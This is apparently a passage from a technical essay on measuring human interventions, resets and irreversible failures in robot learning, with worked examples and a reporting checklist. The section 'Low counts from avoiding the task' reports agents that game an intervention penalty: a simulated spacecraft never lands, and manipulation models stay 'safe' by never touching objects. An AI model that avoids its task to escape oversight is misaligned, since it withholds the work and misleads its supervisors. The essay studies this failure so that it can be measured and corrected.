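The 21 successes took about 218 seconds of human time in total, or 10.4 seconds each, and a single repair took 130 of those seconds. Without that repair, the figure would have been about 4.2 seconds per success. The two avoidable requests account for only about a tenth of the difference in human time between the rules, but nearly two thirds of the difference in interventions per success. Without them, the second rule would have had 4 interventions and a rate of 0.19. Someone who minds being interrupted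 would therefore judge the second rule more harshly than someone who counts only total time.

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in success rates has a p-value of 0.21, and five of the second rule's six interventions came from one session. The researchers had to refit a wrist joint after the first two sessions. Every session under the first rule had a higher success rate than every session under the second, but with three sessions against two, even that result gives a one-sided p-value of 0.1.

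If the true success rates were 79 and 66 per cent, a study would need about 180 attempts per rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At about 16 attempts per session, that is 11 or 12 sessions per rule. Telrandhe and Sharma plan 20 sessions per rule, which should be enough if the attempts are close to independent.

The cost-aware rule has not yet been run on the arm, but a simple version has been applied to the existing logs. It requests help only if a fresh start would improve the chance of success by enough to justify the person's time. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds and a success took about 50 seconds of robot time, so if the person's time and the robot's are equally valuable, the chance has to rise by about 17 percentage points. The estimated improvement was negative at all ten decision points. The rule would have skipped both avoidable requests, but replaying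 a log can't show what the arm would have done next.

### Choosing a task that the scene allows

The robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* chooses its next task according to where the objects are. Its system, FIND, has eight tasks in four pairs. The two tasks in each pair undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene, and the program favours those with low recent success. The model compares images from before and after each attempt to judge the result. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent.

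One six-hour run contained 456 attempts and 30 interventions, an average of one intervention every 12 minutes. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. In 21 cases an object had landed in an awkward pose, in 7 the objects were hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. The researchers attribute the problems mainly to poses that the training data hardly covered. A strict count of unrecoverable states might therefore include only the 2 cases with an object out of reach, although a person had to intervene 30 times.

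In a separate test of success detection, the model judged all 100 image pairs correctly. Its true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would mean 14 wrong labels in a run of this length. A person still assessed 160 test attempts, 20 for each task, at each checkpoint of each run. The researchers also recorded 400 demonstrations and defined the task pairs in advance. People no longer had to reset the scene after every attempt, but much of their work moved to preparation and testing.

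### Programs and machines that do the reset

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write the reset programs. To reset the task of inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, the program finds the card and the slot with a camera, pulls the card out, checks the grip by measuring the gripper's force, and moves the card to a parking position. Other programs judge success. The one for zip ties uses two camera views because a loose tie can look fastened from a single view. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and give feedback on the programs, which the researchers describe as one-time work.

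After that, the agents improve the policies without human intervention, on up to eight stations with two arms each. Limits on movement and gripping force reduce the risk of damage. The paper's acknowledgements nevertheless list five people who operated the fleet. Its main efficiency measures are the share of time the robots spend running experiments and the number of tokens the agents use. Neither would show whether an idle robot is waiting for a person or for an agent to finish writing code.

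Using more robots can also increase the total amount of help needed. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, going from one station to eight cut training time from about 5 hours to 2 but raised total station time from about 5 hours to 16. If every station needed help equally often, the eight stations would need about three times as many interventions in total, and these would come about eight times as often.

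*ENPIRE* reports success rates of up to 99 per cent, but it counts an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a 44 per cent chance of success on each would produce the same 99 per cent rate. The researchers stress that they are not independent, because the policy can respond to its earlier failures. A log still needs a row for each try, since every failed try takes time and could damage something.

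Honda and colleagues used a hand-designed controller to back their small car away from walls. During training on the real car, people only placed it on the track and changed its batteries. This was possible because flexible hoses enclosed the track and the researchers assumed that collisions would damage neither the track nor the car. They leave unrecoverable failures to future work, and they trained only once on each real track.

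In their simulations, the controller was in control for 10 to 22 per cent of the driving time with the new method, and for 22 to 39 per cent when the algorithm treated each crash as the end of an episode. The manual reset count would be zero for both.

A second robot can also do the reset. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier system in which an extra robot picked up fallen balls, and *Find Something You Can't Do* cites a robotic teacher that resets a humanoid. The learning agent doesn't perform these resets, so they still count as manual, but they take no human time unless the second robot fails. The log therefore has to record who or what did each reset.

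### Fewer resets after more collisions

Another way to lower the reset count is to wait longer before resetting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, trained simulated robots to drive through clutter. Ordinary training resets the scene after every collision. Their method lets the robot continue from where it hit the obstacle and resets the scene only after K collisions.

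With K = 2, the robots reached 50, 70 and 80 per cent success at least 36.7 per cent sooner than with immediate resets. After training, they succeeded in 80 per cent of tests in an unfamiliar environment, compared with 74 per cent for robots trained with immediate resets. With K = 50, they did worse than with immediate resets throughout training.

In a variant that discarded near-identical collisions from the training data, raising K from 2 to 50 increased collisions from 231 to 5,587. About 94 per cent of those at K = 50 were near-repeats, often because a robot kept pushing against the same obstacle. Anyone keeping a log could count such a sequence as one accident or as hundreds, so they need a rule for when a collision ends. Honda and colleagues' car, for example, had to stay clear of obstacles for 30 steps before normal driving resumed.

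Wang and colleagues used real robots only to test the finished policies, so their results don't show how much human work the method would save on a real robot. A robot that collides 24 times as often may need fewer resets but more repairs.

### Correcting the robot before a person does

*UniIntervene* lets a person take control of the arm during training. One model detects a lasting lack of progress, and a second policy moves the arm back to a more promising state. Across five tasks on a real arm, people controlled 14.6 per cent of the steps, compared with 34.3 per cent under HiL-SERL. Folding a towel needed the most help with both methods, at 24.1 and 49.8 per cent respectively.

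The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but with 20 tests per task, this is only about 1.4 standard errors. The reduction in human control is larger, but people had done some of the work earlier, in the recorded interventions that the recovery policy learned from. The policy may not cope with failures that those recordings don't cover.

### A sample log row

The following row describes one failed attempt by the mug arm, which runs at 20 steps a second.

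| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Session and attempt | 14, attempt 212 | Groups events that may share a cause |
| Task and policy version | Mug to coaster, version 9 | Separates the task from its undoing |
| Start and end regions | Left side, missing | Shows what the detector reported |
| Outcome | Failure | Gives the success rate |
| Steps and time | 310 steps, 15.5 seconds | Gives robot time |
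| Joint travel | 940° | Estimates wear |
| Step of loss, from video | 287 | Dates the entry into an unrecoverable state |
| Request | Detector, 14:02:10 | Shows who or what asked, and when |
| Help began and ended | 14:09:40, 14:10:05 | Gives waiting time and human time |
| Who or what helped | Person | Separates people from scripts and machines |
| Scene on arrival | Mug on floor, unbroken | Checks the detector |
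| Cause | Pushed over the edge | Separates accidents from the rule for asking |
| Could the robot have continued? | No | Identifies unnecessary help |
| Scene afterwards | Mug upright on left side | Checks the reset |

The person worked for 25 seconds, but the robot waited seven and a half minutes for them to arrive. Robot time, waiting time and human time need separate totals, because recording only the 25 seconds would make the fall look like a minor interruption, and recording only the overall total would make it look like eight minutes of human work.

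Most of these fields can be filled in automatically. The person only has to press a button at the start and end of the visit, choose a cause from a short list and confirm what they found. For attempts that need no help, the last seven fields stay empty.

Some human help isn't part of any attempt, such as changing a battery, refitting a wrist joint or setting up a test. Each event should have its own row with the same time and cause fields. The hours spent recording demonstrations, writing reset programs and building barriers belong in a separate table, because that work may serve many training runs. If a new reset program takes 10 hours to write and saves 20 minutes of human work per run, it takes 30 runs to save as much time as it took to write.

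## Reading the counts beside the success rate

Two robots with the same success rate can need very different amounts of help. Suppose two arms each get the mug to the coaster in 90 per cent of attempts. One leaves the mug on the floor in 0.1 per cent of attempts, and the other does so in 5 per cent. In all other failures, the mug stays on the table within the arm's reach.

Let q be the share of attempts that end in an unrecoverable state. If the risk is the same in every attempt, an arm still has its mug after n attempts with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Its expected number of successes in 100 attempts without help is 0.9 × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰] / q.

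| | Careful arm | Clumsy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate from fresh starts | 90% | 90% |
| Attempts that end in an unrecoverable state | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of still having the mug after 100 attempts alone | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| Expected successes in those 100 attempts | 86 | 18 |

A success rate from fresh starts can't show this difference, because every test begins with the mug back on the table and every failure counts once. More tests would only make the 90 per cent estimate for both arms more precise. When the arm works alone, it loses one attempt if the mug stops short of the coaster, but all its remaining attempts if the mug lands on the floor. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that most robot benchmarks nevertheless score the final outcome, which often hides unsafe behaviour along the way.

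Recording each drop during the tests reveals the difference, but establishing a low drop rate takes many tests. If an arm drops nothing in 100 tests, its true drop rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, it would complete 100 unattended attempts without a drop only about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a drop.

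The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is often wrong. In Zhang and Weihs's peg experiments, the arm succeeded less often the longer it had gone without a reset. A better test for unattended work is to let the robot make repeated attempts without help and report how many it completes before it needs a person.

### Planning with an average future

Some robots behave like the clumsy arm because their planners can't represent the risk. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. It starts from LeWorldModel, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. LeWorldModel's planner predicts the embedding that each candidate plan would lead to, then picks the plan whose prediction is closest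 to the goal image's embedding.

LeWorldModel's training minimises the expected squared error of its predictions, which is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If a push leaves the mug on the table half the time and on the floor half the time, the prediction lies between the two and matches neither.

In the paper's main example, an agent can cross a patch of ice or walk around it. An episode lasts 50 chunks of five actions each. Crossing takes 10 chunks, but half the time the agent falls through and stays there until the episode ends. The expected time for crossing is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 chunks, so the 20-chunk detour is better. The planner crosses anyway, because its averaged prediction doesn't show a fall.

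A theorem in the paper shows that more computation can't solve this problem. It compares two worlds. In the safe world, crossing always leads to an in-between state, from which the agent walks on to the goal. In the dangerous world, crossing leads to the far side with probability 1 − p and into the hole with probability p. The average outcome is the same in both, so a planner that knows only the average has to make the same choice in both. Crossing wastes time in the dangerous world, and the detour wastes time in the safe one. If crossing takes T chunks and an episode lasts L, the two expected losses add up to at least

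⌊ p(L − T) / 2 ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the ice, that is 10 chunks. Such a planner could avoid every fall by always taking the detour, but then it would also walk around ice that is perfectly safe.

Episode length also matters, because the only penalty for a fall is losing the time left in the episode. If episodes lasted 25 chunks, crossing would take 17.5 chunks on average, and an agent following the best plan would fall through the ice half the time. Someone who has to retrieve the robot would want a larger penalty for falling.

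Another weakness of LeWorldModel's planner is that it scores plans by distance. An agent in a hole beside the goal can be closer to it than an agent halfway round the detour. Chowdhury and colleagues' method, CoLaP, samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages the time each would take to reach the goal. A separate network learns to estimate this time from recordings. Its training keeps the estimate at about 1 chunk or less between consecutive frames and pushes it up between random pairs of frames. No recording shows an agent climbing out of the hole, so the estimated time from the hole to the goal becomes very large. A symmetric estimate couldn't do this, because falling in takes one chunk, so the estimate for climbing out would be one chunk too. Like precedence, the estimate depends on what the recordings contain.

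CoLaP succeeded in an average of 66.8 per cent of episodes across nine simulated tasks, with 200 episodes per task. LeWorldModel's own planner averaged 45.4 per cent. The next table compares CoLaP with a planner that uses the same time estimate but only one predicted future.

| Task | One future: success | One future: falls or breakages | One future: other failures | CoLaP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
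| Crossing ice | 77.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Choosing between two doors, one with a cracked floor | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% | 83.5% |
| Reaching past a patch that can break the arm | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Pushing a block near a pit | 36.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 50.5% |

In the ice, door and reaching tasks, every failure was irreversible, so a reader could work out the number of irreversible failures from the success rate. In the pushing task, most failures had causes other than a fall. CoLaP's success rate of 50.5 per cent there is compatible with any fall rate from 0 to 49.5 per cent, so only a separate count could show whether it had fewer falls.

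Giving the single-future planner at least 20 times as many candidate plans halved its rate of falls on the ice, to 12.5 per cent, but hardly changed its accident rates on the other three tasks. CoLaP can also account for the value of gathering information before acting. With a perfect simulator in place of the world model, this ability raised success from 59 to 87 per cent on a task where a switch shows which of two doors is locked. The ability made no difference on the ice, because the fall comes without warning.

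CoLaP did badly on some tasks with objects. In another pushing task, it succeeded in 13.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 37.5 per cent for LeWorldModel's planner. The safe route around the pit was too long for CoLaP's planning horizon, while LeWorldModel's planner pushed the block straight across. Anyone choosing by success rate would pick the riskier planner for that task.

### Low counts from avoiding the task

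An agent can avoid the dangers of a task by never attempting it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent was trained with RLIF, an earlier method that gives a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise. The agent learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

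Landing gently and never landing both earn a total of 0, so the reward gives no reason to prefer landing. The researchers' own method, RIFT, adds a reason. It maximises

E Σ_t γᵗ [ −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω D( π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t) ) ],

where φ is the probability that the supervisor steps in and π₀ is the policy the agent had before this training, usually learned from demonstrations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight ω is small, 0.001 in the landing task, so D mainly serves to choose among policies that avoid interventions. With RIFT, the craft avoided interventions and landed.

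RIFT still needs a starting policy that contains some information about the task. When the researchers started from a policy that was trained only to avoid interventions and landed nearly half the time, RIFT brought no meaningful improvement. They also found that ending the episode at each intervention and giving everything afterwards a value of zero could make an agent avoid interventions even without a penalty, but its success rate collapsed. A reset can therefore act as a hidden penalty, depending on how the learning algorithm treats it.

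Robots that haven't learned to avoid anything can have the same problem. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models on 200 simulated household tasks, with rules against accidents such as tipping over a container. Before training on these tasks, the models broke no rule in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, but they completed at most 1.8 per cent of the tasks. In at least half of the apparently safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

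The remedy in *MANIGUARD* is to report how often the robot engages with the task, which starts when any part of the arm first touches a relevant object. The overall violation rate is then

share of runs that engage × violation rate among those runs.

Training π0.5 raised the share of engaged runs from 41 to 84 per cent and cut the violation rate among them from 54 to 21 per cent, but the overall violation rate fell only from 22.3 to 17.5 per cent. For π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent even though the rate among engaged runs fell. The overall rate predicts how much the owner will have to clean up, while the rate among engaged runs is a better measure of how careful the model is. After training, the two models had almost the same success rate (31.8 and 32.0 per cent), so comparing success rates would not reveal the six-point difference in their overall violation rates. A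 person could easily undo some of these violations, so the number of violations is not a count of irreversible transitions.

Touching the mug is a weak criterion, since an arm could touch it and then stop. *SafeStage* (2026) points out that a policy can also have few violations because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. *SafeManip* (2026) uses a stricter denominator, the number of opportunities for an accident. In its simulated tasks, failed runs had about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but successful runs had some too. For the mug arm, an opportunity could be any push that brings the mug within 5 centimetres of the edge. An arm with 6 falls in 300 such pushes has a rate of 2 per cent, and one with 2 falls in 20 has a rate of 10 per cent. The second arm has fewer falls but is worse at handling the edge, although keeping away from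 it may be sensible if the task allows that. A report should therefore give the number of opportunities beside the rate.

### Agents that never ask, and agents that ask too often

A count of requests can be low because the agent has no way to ask for help, as with MEDAL, whose 10 interventions were all scheduled. Plotting success against cumulative interventions, as Xie and colleagues did, allows methods to be compared after equal amounts of help. Suppose an agent that does not ask for help stops at 15 per cent success after 10 interventions, while one that does ask reaches 80 per cent after 40. If the second agent had already reached 35 per cent by its tenth intervention, it made better use of the same amount of help. A second plot should show success against hours, because an agent that does not ask for help may spend days with nothing to push.

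Neither plot includes losses that nobody noticed, and robots can often misclassify their own results. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines 500 episodes from each of two simulated tasks, all of which the robot had flagged as successful. In the transfer task, 238 of them were failures, and in the insertion task, 159 were.

An audit can estimate the number of missed losses. Suppose an arm makes 1,040 attempts and calls for help after 40 of them. A reviewer watches recordings of 100 randomly chosen attempts from the 1,000 without a call and finds that the mug fell in 3. That suggests about 30 missed falls among the 1,000, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 6 to 85. Reviewing 400 recordings and finding 12 falls would narrow the range to about 16 to 52. The reviewer should count only the attempt in which the mug fell, because later attempts without a mug belong under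 steps spent stuck.

False alarms raise the count instead. PAINT's maze classifier, for example, could cause them by marking harmless open areas as unrecoverable. If 12 of the 40 calls in the log were unnecessary, the arm had 28 genuine losses that led to a call and about 30 that didn't. The raw count of 40 therefore includes fewer than half of the estimated 58 losses.

### Lenient supervisors

When human supervisors decide when to step in, the count depends partly on their patience. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for 24 training runs in total. They tended to intervene after periods in which the robot had stopped making progress, and the quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not they intervened. Many simulated supervisors in earlier work instead step in when a single action is much worse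 than the best one.

The researchers describe this with a simple rule. Let V\*(s) be the value of state s under a well-trained reference policy. The probability of stepping in at time t is

α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise,

where k is how far back the supervisor looks and δ is the least progress they will accept. The researchers ranked six learning algorithms by their final success with this artificial supervisor and with real people, and the two rankings were identical. They had tuned k and δ on human data, but a perfect match between rankings of six has only a 1 in 720 chance of happening at random.

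A lower δ describes a more lenient supervisor, who will produce a lower count with the same robot. This kind of supervision also misses some impending failures. The supervisor will help an arm that hesitates beside the mug, but an arm that pushes the mug briskly towards the edge appears to be making progress until the mug falls.

The intervention counts in *Q-OIL* need the same caution. On a real arm, the new method took almost 30 per cent less human effort than the alternatives, but one person supervised the training, so a change in their patience between runs could look like a difference between methods. A lenient supervisor also gives the agent less to learn from. In Pronovost and colleagues' landing task, RLIF's success rate fell from 62 to 1 per cent when the simulated supervisor reacted 32 steps late, while RIFT's stayed at 99 per cent.

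To limit these effects, researchers should set a written rule before training starts for when to step in, such as after 15 seconds without progress or whenever the mug is within 3 centimetres of the edge. Each supervisor should work with every method, ideally without knowing which one is running. The log should count falls separately from interventions. If a supervisor becomes more lenient, interventions will tend to go down and falls to go up, whereas a more careful robot should lower both.

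### Severity weights

A plain count treats a displaced block and a broken glass as equal. One remedy is a weighted total,

W = Σ_i w_i n_i,

where n_i is the number of events of type i and w_i is the severity of one such event. Suppose Arm A displaces 20 blocks and breaks nothing, while Arm B displaces 4 blocks and breaks 4 glasses. Arm B has the lower count, 8 against 20. If a displaced block has a weight of 1 and a broken glass a weight of 10, Arm B has the higher total, 44 against 20.

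The weights are a judgement, so researchers should choose them before they see the results and publish the separate counts as well. They can also report the weight at which the ranking changes. Here it is 4, so Arm B does less damage only if a broken glass is less than four times as bad as a displaced block. Readers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 4.

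Rare, severe events also make the total uncertain. A count of 4 broken glasses is consistent with an expected number of about 1 to 10 in a run of this length, so Arm B's weighted total could plausibly be from about 15 to 106. Injuries to people should stay out of the sum, because a single injury could go unnoticed in a total that includes a few hundred displaced blocks.

Severity is separate from reversibility. A permanent scratch on the table is trivial, while blocking a fire exit with the arm for ten minutes could be very serious, even though it is fully reversible.

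### Irreversible steps that the task requires

Some tasks, such as cracking an egg, can't succeed without an irreversible step. Subtracting the number of successes from the count of irreversible transitions works well enough when all the damage comes from failed attempts, but it misses damage done during successful ones. For example, an arm that glues handles onto mugs might attach a handle perfectly and also glue the mug to the table.

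A better remedy is to list the permitted irreversible steps in advance, with the conditions for each, and count every other irreversible step as avoidable. The list could permit gluing only when the mug is in its holder and the handle is the right way up. Peng and colleagues use such conditions in two groups of tasks, where the robot must put a lid on a container before moving it or close a jar before lifting it. A program checks the order at every step and records a violation if the order is wrong, even if the robot succeeds.

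Software agents also take irreversible steps, such as sending emails or deleting files, and recent work rates these actions before an agent takes them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that the agent can only compensate for (such as by sending a correction to an email), and actions that nothing can repair. They measure how easily the agent can adapt if the user changes the request by the share of a task's tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse, and they suggest leaving irreversible steps until later. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would undo an action, so that a person can inspect them before approving it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five classes and apply them to 536 tools, but their tests show that a tool's name isn't enough to determine its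 class. After the program closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while a page that saved every edit recovered the text in all three. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original but erased later work by someone else. A rating therefore has to specify what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. Waghmare and Sufi also stress that rating reversibility doesn't replace rating severity, and their scheme lets a person authorise an irreversible action.

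### A reporting checklist

Published results often leave out the information needed for these checks. *Mulligan* (2026) compares several systems for training real robots and finds that each paper counts scripted resets and planned stops in "training time" differently. Some papers report neither the number of interventions nor their total length. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that success rates with retries aren't equivalent to those without.

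A report on a reset-free robot should include:

1. The success rate at the first attempt and with retries, the number of tests, and the starting positions.
2. The share of tests that ended in an unrecoverable state, and the number of attempts the robot completed in a row without help.
3. Separate totals for scheduled, requested and forced resets, entries into unrecoverable states, and other irreversible transitions, including any that a simulator rolled back.
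4. The number of attempts, engaged attempts and opportunities for an accident, so that readers can calculate rates.
5. Plots of success against cumulative interventions and against hours.
6. The share of calls that were unnecessary, and an estimate of missed losses from a random audit.
7. The rule for stepping in, the number of supervisors, and human time split by cause, as Telrandhe and Sharma do.
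8. Counts for each type of damage, the severity weights, and the weight at which the ranking of methods changes.
9. The irreversible steps that the task permits, and the number that fell outside those limits.
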